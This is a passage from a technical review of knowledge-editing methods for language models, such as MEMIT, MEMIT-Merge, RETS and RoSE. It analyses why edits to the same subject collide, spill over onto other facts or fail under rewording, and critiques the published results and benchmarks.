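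Recomputing the target works perfectly in this example only because the language shift doesn't change the country block. In a real model, the editor optimises the second shift for its own answer, and that objective doesn't include preserving the earlier edit. If the shift also changes the country, the first edit is lost, even though the formula didn't average it away. Sequential edits to one subject can therefore fail because its attributes are entangled, while joint edits can fail even if the attributes are perfectly separate.

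### Tests with several edits per subject

CounterFact has too few facts per subject to test this properly, so Duan and colleagues built a new benchmark, S2RKE (Same-subject Related Knowledge Editing), from the knowledge base YAGO. It has 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject, compared with CounterFact's 1.1. Every subject has at least three records, and some have 13. For the film *Double Xposure*, for example, the edits change the location from China to a county in Poland, the year from 2012 to 1910, and the running time from 6,300 seconds to 7,200.

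Before building it, the researchers ran a pilot with the CounterFact subjects that had enough records. They used MEMIT to make the same total number of edits to GPT-J, with one, two or three edits per subject. Efficacy and generalisation fell as the number per subject rose. Specificity and perplexity (a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text) stayed the same, so the damage was limited to the edits themselves.

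The main experiment used three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B) and six editing methods. Three of the methods, ROME, MEMIT and PMET, write values for keys at the subject's name. PMET is a variant of MEMIT that also takes attention into account when it computes the values. The other methods were fine-tuning; MEND, which trains small networks to predict weight changes; and KN, which looks for individual neurons that express a fact. For each method, Duan and colleagues compared a set of edits to one subject with a set of edits to different subjects, and repeated each test 30 times. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when the edits shared a subject. The other three methods performed about equally well on both sets, but they were less effective to begin with, so their performance had less room to fall.

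To test whether later edits damage earlier ones, Duan and colleagues varied the last edit in a sequence so that its subject was either the same as the first edit's or different. The first edit scored much lower when the two shared a subject. They call this effect related knowledge perturbation.

They attribute the collision to the keys. When they used MEMIT to make two edits to the same subject in GPT-J, the two keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that the keys are the cause, because two edits to one person have more in common than their keys. The second edit might also have changed the first attribute through entanglement, which would lower the first edit's success rate too.

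The pilot varies the number of edits per subject, not the number of facts the model learned about the subject, so whether dense knowledge is harder to edit remains untested. A key collision requires only two edits to one name, even if the model learned only those two facts about it.

### One value for each subject

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, separated the effect of the shared subject from that of the facts. They collected 100 relations of people from Wikidata, with one object for each, and attached all of them to the name John Smith. They then made a second set of edits with the same relations and objects but a different name for each fact. Dennis W. Sciama might be the doctoral advisor of John Smith in the first set and of Paul Morand in the second.

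MEMIT worked almost perfectly when it made all 100 edits together on different names, but when the edits shared one name, its success rate dropped sharply at two edits and was below 50% at ten.

Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, changes only how MEMIT chooses its values. It groups the edits by subject and looks for one value $v$ that makes the model give all of the group's new answers:

$$v = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{j} -\log P_v(o_j \mid s, r_j)$$

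Here $P_v$ is the probability that the model gives object $o_j$ for relation $r_j$ of subject $s$ when the value at the name is $v$. Edits that share a key then also share a target, so averaging the targets no longer loses anything, as in the last row of the Paris example. The table shows success rates in percent for batches of 100.

| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
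|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99 | 38 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99 | 31 | 67 |

The paper's abstract reports a success rate above 90% for MEMIT-Merge at batch sizes where MEMIT succeeds about 50% of the time. MEMIT is already below 50% with ten edits to one subject, so those batches must contain roughly ten edits or fewer. This is consistent with the last column, because a value that has to produce ten new answers is much easier to find than one that has to produce a hundred.

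MEMIT may have achieved less on the John Smith edits than the table suggests. Failing methods repeatedly scored 23% in these experiments, in different models and with both sets of names, so an unedited model might score about the same. MEMIT's specificity was higher on the John Smith edits (98% to 100%) than on the others (82% to 93%), probably because it barely changed the model, as Dong and colleagues point out.

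A batch of 100 facts about one person is more a stress test than a realistic task. All the results for a shared subject also depend on a single, very common name, which many people in the training text presumably share. The results could be different for an entity the model knows more definitely.

### When keys are similar but not identical

Keys for one subject can differ if the text before the name differs. Dong and colleagues used this to vary the keys while keeping the subject and the facts the same. They measured the average distance between the keys in a batch for two ways of wording the edits:

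| Wording | One subject | Different subjects |
|---|---|---|
| "John Smith's father is" | 0 | 25.8 |
| "The name of the father of John Smith is" | 10.5 | 26.2 |

In the smaller Qwen model, MEMIT did worst when the distance was 0, better at about 10, and best at about 25. This is stronger evidence for the key explanation than the comparison between subjects, because the facts about John Smith were the same in both wordings. But the wording also affects how the model recalls the relation, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Putting the relation first is only a partial solution, because an edit tied to that wording still has to work when a question starts with the name.

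A small calculation shows how similar keys have to be before they cause trouble. Suppose that two keys have length one, that $C$ is a quarter of the identity matrix, so that $c$ is again 4, and that the layer starts with an output of zero for both keys. After a joint edit, the output for the first key contains the two targets in these proportions:

| Cosine between the keys | Weight of its own target | Weight of the other target |
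|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Moderate overlap between keys does little harm, and most of the loss comes when they are almost the same. Real keys are mostly either very similar or nearly unrelated. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, measured a similarity of 0.88 to 0.92 between keys for one subject across statements, questions and instructions, against about 0.04 between keys for different subjects. They also found that the gradients for different relations of one subject were nearly at right angles, so the relations call for different but not opposite changes at the subject's name.

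Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, derived the general version of this mixing. If $r_j$ is the gap that edit $j$ needs to close, the change that an update makes for edit $i$ is a weighted sum of all the gaps:

$$\Delta W\,k_i = \sum_j \beta_{ij}\, r_j, \qquad \beta_{ij} = k_j^{\top} M^{-1} k_i$$

where $M$ is the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over all the edits. Ideally, $\beta_{ii}$ would be 1 and the other weights 0. Adding another edit with key $k_j$ reduces the weight of edit $i$'s own gap by

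$$\frac{(k_i^{\top} M^{-1} k_j)^2}{1 + k_j^{\top} M^{-1} k_j}$$

which can never be negative. More edits to one subject therefore keep lowering the weight of each edit's own target, while edits to other subjects barely matter because their keys are nearly at right angles. Dai and colleagues checked this for two example subjects. As they edited more facts about a subject together, each fact's own weight remained the largest but fell steadily, and the weights of the subject's other facts grew.

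Their method, EAMET, reduces the problem by choosing targets that are about as similar to each other as their keys are. It finds the targets one at a time and penalises a new one if its similarity to the earlier targets differs from the similarity between the corresponding keys. Edits with nearly identical keys therefore get nearly identical targets, which makes EAMET a gradual version of merging. Dai and colleagues report that earlier methods become much less accurate when several edited facts share a subject, while EAMET remains highly accurate.

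One part of the penalty applies only to the most similar keys. Removing it lowered efficacy by about three percentage points on zsRE, where many facts share a subject, and by about two on CounterFact, where almost none do. Removing the other part, which compares the whole pattern of similarities, lowered efficacy by about one point on zsRE and six on CounterFact. The difference between datasets for the first part is small, but in the direction the explanation predicts.

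Keys can also collide when the edits have different subjects. In prompts such as "The twin city of Paris is", the words before the name are the same for every city, and the keys become very similar. MEMIT's efficacy on this relation was close to zero in Llama 2 7B, so similar keys are enough to cause the failure.

Key similarity depends on the layer. In Llama 2 7B, the keys of different facts were on average nearly twice as similar at layer 8 as at layer 4. When Dai and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits with EAMET, editing layers 3 and 4 gave an efficacy of 89.1%, compared with 77.6% for layers 4 to 8. But in RAVEL, the middle layers of this model were better for isolating a city's country, so an editor may face a trade-off between keeping entities apart and keeping one entity's attributes apart.

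Key similarity doesn't explain every difference between models. The average similarity between CounterFact keys is 0.05 in Llama 2 7B and 0.19 in Falcon 7B, yet in tests with 10,000 edits, MEMIT's efficacy was 25% in Llama and 89% in Falcon. Other properties of a model can therefore matter more than key similarity when the keys are mostly distinct. Nearly all of these facts have different subjects, so the result doesn't contradict the explanation of why edits to the same subject collide.

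### The editor's key and the model's storage

Fine-tuning doesn't calculate a key at the name, so it can help test whether these failures occur only because a model stores an entity's facts in a form that makes them hard to change separately. If so, fine-tuning should also do worse on edits that share a subject. The table gives the results of Dong and colleagues for batches of 100, in percent.

| Model | Success, different subjects | Success, one subject | Specificity, one subject |
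|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23 | 26 | 95 |
| GPT-J | 47 | 52 | 23 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 73 | 67 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23 | 28 | 99 |

Fine-tuning did slightly better when the edits shared a subject in three models, and slightly worse in Llama. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem is specific to methods built like MEMIT. The Qwen results can't support that conclusion, because fine-tuning hardly worked on either set of edits. The GPT-J and Llama results are more informative because success rates were high enough for a drop to show, but specificity was very poor in both models.

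The test set may explain this pattern. Each relation occurs only once, so a model can pass by answering "Dennis W. Sciama" whenever a prompt asks for anyone's doctoral advisor. It would not need to connect the answer to John Smith, so it would not matter whether the edits shared a subject. Such a model would also give wrong answers about other people, as the low specificity suggests. A fairer test would use several objects per relation and a better form of fine-tuning, such as the one Yang and colleagues used.

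The improvement from merging is therefore the better evidence. MEMIT-Merge uses the same model, layers and update formula as MEMIT and changes only the targets, and it raises the success rate by 24 to 36 percentage points. At least that much of the failure comes from assigning several different values to one key. A key collision comes mainly from how the editor sets its keys and targets, and it would occur even if the model had learned every fact about John Smith from a separate passage.

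One constraint does come from the model, because its state at the subject's name can't depend on a relation that comes later. Mainstream locate-then-edit methods still take their key at the name because, as Liu and colleagues note, this works best in practice. An editor that changes only the MLPs at the name therefore has to put all the new attributes into one vector, however it computes its targets.

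The MEMIT-Merge results show that one vector can hold quite a few facts about a subject. When the batch of edits is small, inserting a single new value at "John Smith" makes the unedited later layers give more than 90% of the new answers. This fits the account in which later layers select attributes from a combined vector. It is stronger evidence than fitting linear maps to a model's states, because the researchers changed the vector and the model used it. However, gradient descent built this vector to produce the new answers, so the result does not show that the model originally stored its facts about anyone this way.

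It is also unclear why merging still fails on 29% to 49% of the edits in a batch of 100. The vector may be too short to hold so many attributes, as in the toy models of Ravfogel and colleagues, or gradient descent may not find a value that works for all of them. Length can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-J and Llama 3 8B both use vectors of 4,096 numbers but their failure rates differ by 20 percentage points. Even when a merged value produces all the new answers, many of them disappear when someone asks for the same facts in different words.

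## What one edit does to other facts and to new phrasings

When a subject has been edited only once, the edit usually still works when the question is reworded, as ROME's high generalisation score showed. But such edits also change the answers to unrelated questions, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call the over-generalising problem. In an example from their paper, *Relation Also Knows*, ROME changes Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, and the model then answers that he plays for Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona.

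### Spill-over onto the subject's other relations

To measure the problem, the researchers wrote prompts about relations that CounterFact never edits, with separate sets for people, places, organisations and products. The unedited model's top answer counts as correct, so that model scores 100% by construction. An edited model passes if it still assigns this answer a higher probability than the edit's new object. For Messi, Barcelona has to stay more probable than Chinese. The test is lenient, because a model whose top answer is Shanghai Shenhua could still pass.

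Even so, ROME scored only 41.1% on the subject's other relations in GPT-2 XL. On nearly six in ten unrelated questions about the subject, the new object became more probable than the original answer. Other methods did better on this test, but their edits carried over to fewer rewordings. MEMIT scored 61.3% on other relations and 79.5% on rewordings, while MEND scored 85.6% and 53.1%. Fine-tuning fits this pattern somewhat less well, with scores of 74.9% and 47.8%. The carryover of edits to rewordings and their leakage into other relations may therefore be partly the same effect.

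An edit at the name can't depend on the relation that follows, but ROME's objective includes one safeguard, which keeps the model's predictions for "Messi is a" close to what they were. That probably helps preserve the fact that he is a footballer, but it doesn't protect the fact about which club he plays for.

### Editing at the relation instead

Liu and colleagues' remedy, RETS, moves the edit to the last token of the relation, such as "of" in "Paris is a city in the country of". By the middle-late layers, attention has brought information about Paris to this token, so the key there can depend on both the subject and the relation. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, RETS edits layer 36.

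They chose this position after adding noise to the relation's words and restoring one activation at a time. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an MLP or attention output at the last relation token raised the answer's probability by 2.23 percentage points on average, while restoring one elsewhere raised it by at most 0.06. That token was also the last in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so a large effect there is unsurprising.

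The key at this position depends more on the relation than on the subject. Keys for the same relation with different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.39 for keys from rewordings of one fact. An edit made there to a fact about Paris can therefore spread more easily to the same question about Lyon than to a reworded question about Paris.

To restrain this, RETS collects the keys of 20,000 CounterFact prompts at the same position and adds them to the associations that the update should preserve. If $K_r$ contains these keys, $k$ is the key for the edit and $v$ its new value, the update is

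$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - Wk)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}k}, \qquad u = (C + K_r K_r^{\top})^{-1}k$$

The inverse shrinks the directions that many of these prompts share, so the edit relies more on whatever distinguishes Paris from other cities. The table shows scores in percent. Efficacy was at least 99.9% in every row.

| Model and method | Rewordings | Same relation, other subjects | Same subject, other relations |
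|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS without the added keys | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J, RETS without the added keys | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |

The added keys repair most of the damage to other subjects, but they come from the same dataset as the test and might help less with relations outside it. They also make the model's generated text noticeably less fluent. Moving the edit mostly changes which facts it damages. Averaged over efficacy and these three scores, RETS is slightly ahead of ROME in GPT-2 XL and slightly behind it in GPT-J.

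RETS might also avoid key collisions, because a prompt about Paris's country and a prompt about its language should have different keys at their last tokens. But the researchers applied it to only one edit at a time.

### Splitting the subject representation

An editor can also keep writing at the name and choose the new value more carefully. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, train a small network to split the subject representation into two vectors, one for the relation that the edit targets and one for the subject's other facts. Suppose the edit changes the president of the United States from Biden to Trump. During training, the network has to meet these conditions:

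- With the first vector in place of the subject representation, the model still names the original president.
- With the second vector in its place, the model still answers a sample of other questions, such as the capital.
- A second small network can rebuild the original representation from the two vectors.
- The two vectors differ from each other, which a separate term in the training objective encourages.

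The DiKE editing method then adjusts only the first vector until the rebuilt representation gives the new answer. The weight update also penalises any change to the second vector. The two networks need training only once and then work for later edits.

The researchers first confirmed the problem with 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, using ROME, AlphaEdit, MEND and a form of fine-tuning. The edits damaged other facts about the same subject more than facts about different entities. They report that DiKE preserves same-subject facts substantially better in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and performs comparably to other leading methods in general editing. DiKE still writes one vector at the name, so some of the spill-over from earlier methods must come from how they choose that vector. The RAVEL results also support this, since penalising side effects there removed most of them.

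The split depends on information that the model lacks at the name. The network receives both the state at the name and the state at the end of the prompt, which reflects the relation. An editor can use this information because it is given the fact to change.

Zhang and colleagues treat facts with the same subject as the edited fact, but a different relation and object, as logically independent of the edit. That is reasonable for a country's president and its capital. But an edit that moves Paris to Japan should also change which continent Paris is on, even though that fact has a different relation and object.

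### Why merged edits fail when the wording changes

Several merged edits to one subject have the reverse problem: they don't carry over well enough to new phrasings. Liu and colleagues, largely the same group that developed RETS, studied this in "Beyond the Covariance Trap". They tested MEMIT-Merge, which gives all the edits to a subject one shared value, and measured an efficacy of 99.2% on S2RKE in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Efficacy fell to 75.5% when they asked for the same facts through instructions such as "write a short answer for the following question".

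They explain the drop with two quantities. The tolerance radius $R$ is the length of the largest random vector that they can add to an edit's value while the model still reliably gives the new answer (in over 90% of trials). The activation deviation $D$ is how far the edit's contribution at the name moves when the wording changes:

$$D = \|\Delta W\,(\tilde{k} - k)\|$$

Here $k$ is the subject's key in the original wording and $\tilde{k}$ is its key in the new wording. The paper's hypothesis is that an edit still works in the new wording if $D \le R$. The table gives the averages.

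| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance radius, one edit | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| Tolerance radius, merged edits | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| Deviation, standard update | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| Deviation, identity matrix in place of $C$ | 17.4 | 2.2 |

#### The smaller radius

The researchers attribute the smaller radius to the nearly right angles between the gradients for different relations (cosines of 0.04 to 0.08 in Qwen). A single edit only has to move the value far enough in one direction, and it can overshoot. A merged value has to satisfy several separate conditions, so it probably ends up closer to the edge of what each one allows.

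They suggest that single edits have a large radius because the model overfits and tends to produce the new object whenever the subject comes up. If so, a single edit holds up under new wording for the same reason that it spills over onto the subject's other relations.

#### The covariance matrix

The deviation is large even though the keys barely change with the wording. Liu and colleagues attribute this to $C$, the matrix that protects old facts in MEMIT's formula. The formula uses the inverse of $C$, which magnifies differences in directions where ordinary keys vary little.

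A small example shows how strong this can be. Let $C$ be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, so that ordinary keys hardly vary in the second direction. Suppose that the key is (1, 0.1) in the original wording and (1, 0) in the new one, which gives a cosine of 0.995. These are the fractions of the intended change that each wording receives:

| | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| With $C$ | 0.67 | 0.33 |
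| With the identity matrix | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With $C$, an almost invisible change in the key halves the effect of the edit.

#### How far the explanation goes

Liu and colleagues call the failure a deterministic result of the deviation $D$ exceeding the radius $R$, which seems too strong. In Qwen, the average deviation is above the average radius, yet the model still follows three quarters of the instructions correctly. The radius is also measured using noise in random directions, whereas a new wording shifts the activations in a particular direction that may matter more or less. The deviation also doesn't include how the words after the name affect the answer. The comparison is better used as a rough guide to which edits are fragile.

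#### RoSE

Their method, RoSE, makes two changes to MEMIT-Merge. It replaces $C$ with the identity matrix to reduce the deviation. To increase the radius, it averages the gradient for each relation over eight wordings before combining the relations. In Llama, the first change alone would not meet their criterion, because a deviation of 2.2 is still above the radius of 1.7.

The table shows scores in percent when the prompts are instructions.

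| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unedited | 26.0 | 38.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 22.4 | 41.2 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT-Merge | 75.1 | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RoSE | 87.3 | 66.9 | 64.8 |

Removing either change made RoSE worse, though both reduced versions still beat MEMIT-Merge. Part of the gain from averaging may come from using more kinds of wording, since MEMIT-Merge finds its value using only declarative sentences.

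The specificity test uses unrelated facts, such as the location of Bavaria after edits to Imo State in Nigeria. It therefore doesn't show whether merged edits damage the subject's unedited relations, as single edits did.

The Imo State example also suggests that the benchmark is harder than realistic editing. The edits place the state in a Welsh county, make the French city of Metz its capital, and give it coordinates in central Europe. When asked where the state is, the model answered Poland after MEMIT-Merge and the Welsh county after RoSE. Perhaps it is easier to edit several new facts into a model when they fit together.

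More natural facts were no easier to edit, however. The researchers also took facts about people from long conversations, edited them in five to ten at a time, and then asked questions about them. Qwen's answers overlapped with the correct ones by 11.3% before editing, 15.9% after MEMIT-Merge and 21.9% after RoSE.

### Whether the keys of different entities interfere

$C$ is meant to protect facts about other entities. Liu and colleagues argue that it can be removed because this protection is unnecessary: keys for different subjects already overlap very little, with an average cosine of 0.04 in Qwen and about 0.11 in Llama. The specificity scores support this argument, at least for small batches.

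Hu, Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They describe overlap between the keys of unrelated facts as the fundamental reason that models fail after many successive edits. Starting from ROME's formula, they derive how far $n$ edits move the output for an unedited key $k_j$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}\,\delta_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{k_i^{\top} C^{-1} k_j}{k_i^{\top} C^{-1} k_i}$$

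Here $\delta_i$ is the gap that edit $i$ had to close. The overlap $p_{ij}$ is 1 for identical keys and 0 for keys at right angles after whitening, a rescaling based on $C$ that makes keys vary equally in all directions.

Hu and colleagues measured these overlaps for 128 CounterFact facts in every layer of 11 models. Most were close to zero, but some pairs overlapped in every layer. In the first layer of GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap of 1.00, as did Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. The researchers suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning, and note that both men are native Russian speakers. A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair end alike, and at the first layer the model has barely combined the last token with the rest of the name.

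Model size can't explain the conflict between the two claims, because both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B. Both also found that larger models' keys are at least as well separated as smaller models'.

The choice of layer explains some of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues found more overlap in later layers, and in the last layer of Llama 3 8B the keys did not tend to be at right angles to each other before whitening. Liu and colleagues studied layers in the first half of their models, where locate-then-edit methods usually make their edits.

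The number of edits probably matters most. Suppose that every edit closes a gap of the same size and has an overlap of 0.04 with some old key. If all the side effects point the same way, 25 edits move the old output as far as one edit moves its own target. If they point in random directions, the total grows with the square root of the number of edits, so the same shift takes 625 edits. An overlap that is harmless in a batch of four can therefore become serious over hundreds of edits. According to Hu and colleagues, ROME and MEMIT degrade severely after dozens or hundreds of successive edits. RoSE's overall score in Llama also fell, from 67.3 after 20 successive edits to 59.2 after 40.

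A few pairs of keys can also overlap a lot even when the average overlap is low. The keys for iPhone 11 and iPhone 16 have a cosine of about 0.5. When Liu and colleagues edited the model to say that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it also attributed the iPhone 11 to him or his company. This happened with both RoSE and MEMIT-Merge, so keeping $C$ did not prevent it.

The two findings are largely compatible, but calling overlap the fundamental reason goes too far. GPT-J performed far better after 10,000 joint MEMIT edits than after 10,000 successive ROME edits, even though the model's original keys were the same in both cases. The methods also differ in other ways, but overlap seems to cause the most harm when a method makes each edit without accounting for the earlier ones.

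### Damage to the arrangement of many entities

Models may also represent related entities in an orderly arrangement, such as a ring for the months of the year. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested what an edit does to such an arrangement. They placed the same 2,048 invented entities on three circles, in a different random order on each. Every entity has eight relations per circle, one for each neighbour up to four steps away in either direction. A two-layer transformer trained on random walks through these facts learned nearly all of them, and its internal states formed rings that matched the circles.

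The researchers then used ROME to give one entity a wrong neighbour. To measure the distortion, they calculated the distance between the representations of every pair of entities. If $M$ contains these distances, the distortion is

$$\frac{\|M_{after} - M_{before}\|}{\|M_{before}\|}$$

The table shows the average effect on facts from a circle that the editor was supposed to preserve.

| Steps between the old and new neighbour | Change in recall (percentage points) | Distortion |
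|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

An edit that moved the answer by two or more steps destroyed most of the model's knowledge of an unrelated circle. Even edits that corrected an error reduced recall by about 22 points on average.

Nishi and colleagues argue that the distortion causes the loss of accuracy, but acknowledge that they haven't proved it. Alternatively, a more distant answer may require a larger change to the weights, which then causes both.

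The damage is also far worse than in pretrained models, where a single ROME edit leaves most facts about other subjects intact. To see a similar effect in Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers used MEMIT to make 36 edits to the order of the months, changing, for example, which month comes eight months after January. As the edited answers went from one month off to three, the ring in which the model represents the months became more distorted, and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell.

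Each invented entity has 24 facts, far more than a subject in CounterFact, and this might make the damage worse. But every entity has the same number of facts, so the experiment can't show whether editing an entity with fewer facts would do less damage.

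## Whether well-known entities are harder to rewrite

Real entities differ greatly in how much a language model stores about them, unlike the invented entities in the ring experiment. Whether the well-known ones are harder to edit depends on the measure: changing the target answer, making the change survive rewording, or keeping other facts intact. An edit can do well on one of these and badly on another, as ROME's single edits did.

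The answer also depends on what "well-known" means. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) collects several measures for each entity, including the page views, incoming links and length of its Wikipedia page, and the number of Wikidata triples that contain it. *TailNLG* (2026) separates well-known from obscure entities by their number of Wikidata claims, which puts London in the first group and the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel in the second. The number of claims is close to the number of facts about an entity, so some researchers measure fame by a quantity that a study of dense knowledge would need to separate from fame.

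### Whether the target answer changes

Gottesman and colleagues tested how easily a false statement in the prompt overrides what their 1-billion-parameter model learned from Wikipedia. They used PopQA questions that the model had answered correctly at least once during training. A typical prompt was "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and the edit succeeded if the model continued with "Rome". They tried up to 50 false answers per question, each of the right type and mentioned alongside the subject somewhere in the training text.

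Edits worked best when the subject and its original answer had appeared together in at most ten training steps, and worse when they had done so in 100 or more. How often the subject had appeared with the new answer had a smaller effect. For example, an edit that made Rome the new answer for France worked better if the two had rarely appeared together in training. Perhaps a model trained on many texts that mention both has learned some other relation between them, which interferes with the new one.

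The resistance developed during training. At the first checkpoint tested, between 58% and 78% of edits succeeded, depending on how common the two pairs were. After about one pass through the data, the model was much more resistant for common pairs. Facts were also easier to override if the model's answer had switched more often between right and wrong during training. None of these tests changed the weights, so they measure how firmly a model keeps to an old answer, not how hard that answer is to overwrite.

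Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Model Editing via Knowledge Spectrum*, changed the model's weights and found that edits to famous subjects succeeded more often. They grouped about 2,000 questions from a news quiz by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views and by whether the model already knew the answer. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model and method | Famous | Not famous | Known | Unknown |
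|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 36 | 31 | 30 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 48 | 42 | 42 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | 88 | 82 | 84 | 88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuning | 54 | 45 | 42 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MEMIT | 64 | 55 | 67 | 73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlphaEdit | 82 | 76 | 82 | 87 |

The differences are small but in the same direction in every row. Applying AlphaEdit five times instead of once raised the larger model's success rate for obscure subjects from 82% to 87%, while the rate for famous subjects stayed at 88%.

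Pan and colleagues suggest that famous entities have clearer internal representations, which editing methods can locate more easily. This seems doubtful as stated, because MEMIT and AlphaEdit normally edit the same preset layers for every subject. The content of the questions could also explain the difference. The correct answers in a news quiz are true, and a model that stores many facts about a subject may assign them a relatively high probability before any edit.

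Pan and colleagues' results for known and unknown facts seem to agree with those of Gottesman and colleagues, but are hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues count a fact as known if the model can already produce the target answer, so it is unclear what the edit is supposed to change, or why fine-tuning would fail in 70% of these cases.

### Whether the change survives rewording

An earlier study by Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, reached the conclusion that popular knowledge is harder to edit robustly. The researchers sorted CounterFact edits by three measures:

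- Frequency is the monthly page views of the subject.
- Connection is the number of Wikidata statements about the subject.
- Co-occurrence is the number of two-step paths in Wikidata between the subject and the original answer.

With ROME and MEMIT, success on the edit's own wording stayed high, falling only slightly as these measures increased. Success on rewordings fell much more. The table shows roughly how far it fell below each method's average, in percent.

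| Measure | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 14 | 11 |
| Connection | 21 | 13 |
| Co-occurrence | 9 | 7 |

Of the three measures, connection is the closest to a count of facts per subject, and it is associated with the largest drops. This suggests that subjects with more facts may be harder to rewrite, but Ma and colleagues did not compare subjects with similar page views and different numbers of statements. Their Wikidata query also has no filter, so it would count an entity's names in every language along with its facts. Famous entities have names in more languages, which makes connection even harder to separate from fame.

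Another of their experiments suggests why well-known subjects could be harder to edit. Before asking about the edited fact, the researchers showed the model a passage from the subject's Wikipedia page, with the original answer removed. In Llama 2 7B, this reduced ROME's success rate from 99.9% to 55.7%, and the model gave the original answer in 26.3% of cases. MEMIT's success rate fell from 99.9% to 81.2%. Other facts about a subject may help the model recall the old answer, and there are more such facts about a well-known subject. However, the passage also made the prompt much longer, and that alone could weaken an edit.

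Conversation had a similar effect. The researchers made 50 successful MEMIT edits, then had GPT-4 chat with each edited model about related topics for up to five turns. In 38% of the conversations, the model went back to the original answer.

Ma and colleagues also found that editing benchmarks mostly cover obscure subjects. Typical subjects in CounterFact and zsRE get 100 to 1,000 page views a month, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for those in two common question-answering datasets. Even with worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B gave the original answer for only 57% of the CounterFact facts. Success rates on these benchmarks may therefore overstate how well editing works for the entities people ask about, especially when people phrase the questions themselves.

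### Whether the subject's other facts survive

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, varied the number of links per entity in a set of invented facts. They trained small GPT-2 models on these facts, which covered 200 entities and 50 relations. Each training example had three tokens, one each for the subject, relation and object, and every entity and relation had five interchangeable names.

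The researchers built two versions of this world. In the even version, every pair of entities was equally likely to have a link, so most entities had a similar number of links. In the skewed version, a few entities had many links and most had few, as in real knowledge graphs. The researchers then used ROME to change single facts and measured the rank correlation between the subject's number of links and the resulting loss of accuracy.

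| World and model | Correlation of links with loss | Subject's other facts kept | Facts with the same relation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 6 layers | 0.26 | 57% | 100% |
| Even, 12 layers | 0.32 | 40% | 100% |
| Even, 24 layers | 0.33 | 36% | 99% |
| Skewed, 6 layers | 0.82 | 48% | 100% |
| Skewed, 12 layers | 0.89 | 25% | 100% |
| Skewed, 24 layers | 0.94 | 17% | 100% |

The last two columns fit the earlier explanation of why edits made at the subject's name spill over. The model was more likely to lose another fact about the subject when that fact's relation had a representation similar to the edited relation's.

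The correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 look like strong evidence that densely connected entities are harder to edit safely, but simple counting could produce them. The researchers' formula subtracts the accuracy after an edit from a single accuracy for the unedited model, so the loss appears to cover all the facts in the world. Suppose that there are $T$ facts in total, and that editing a subject with $F$ facts destroys a share $q$ of its other facts. The overall loss is then

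$$I = \frac{q\,(F-1)}{T}$$

With $q = 0.5$, an edit destroys 2 of the subject's other facts if it has 5 facts in total, and 20 if it has 41, even though each other fact is equally likely to survive in both cases. A constant $q$ would also explain the weaker correlations in the even world, where $F$ varies much less. Showing that each fact is more fragile when a subject has more facts would require evidence that $q$ itself grows with $F$.

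### Damage across a network of facts

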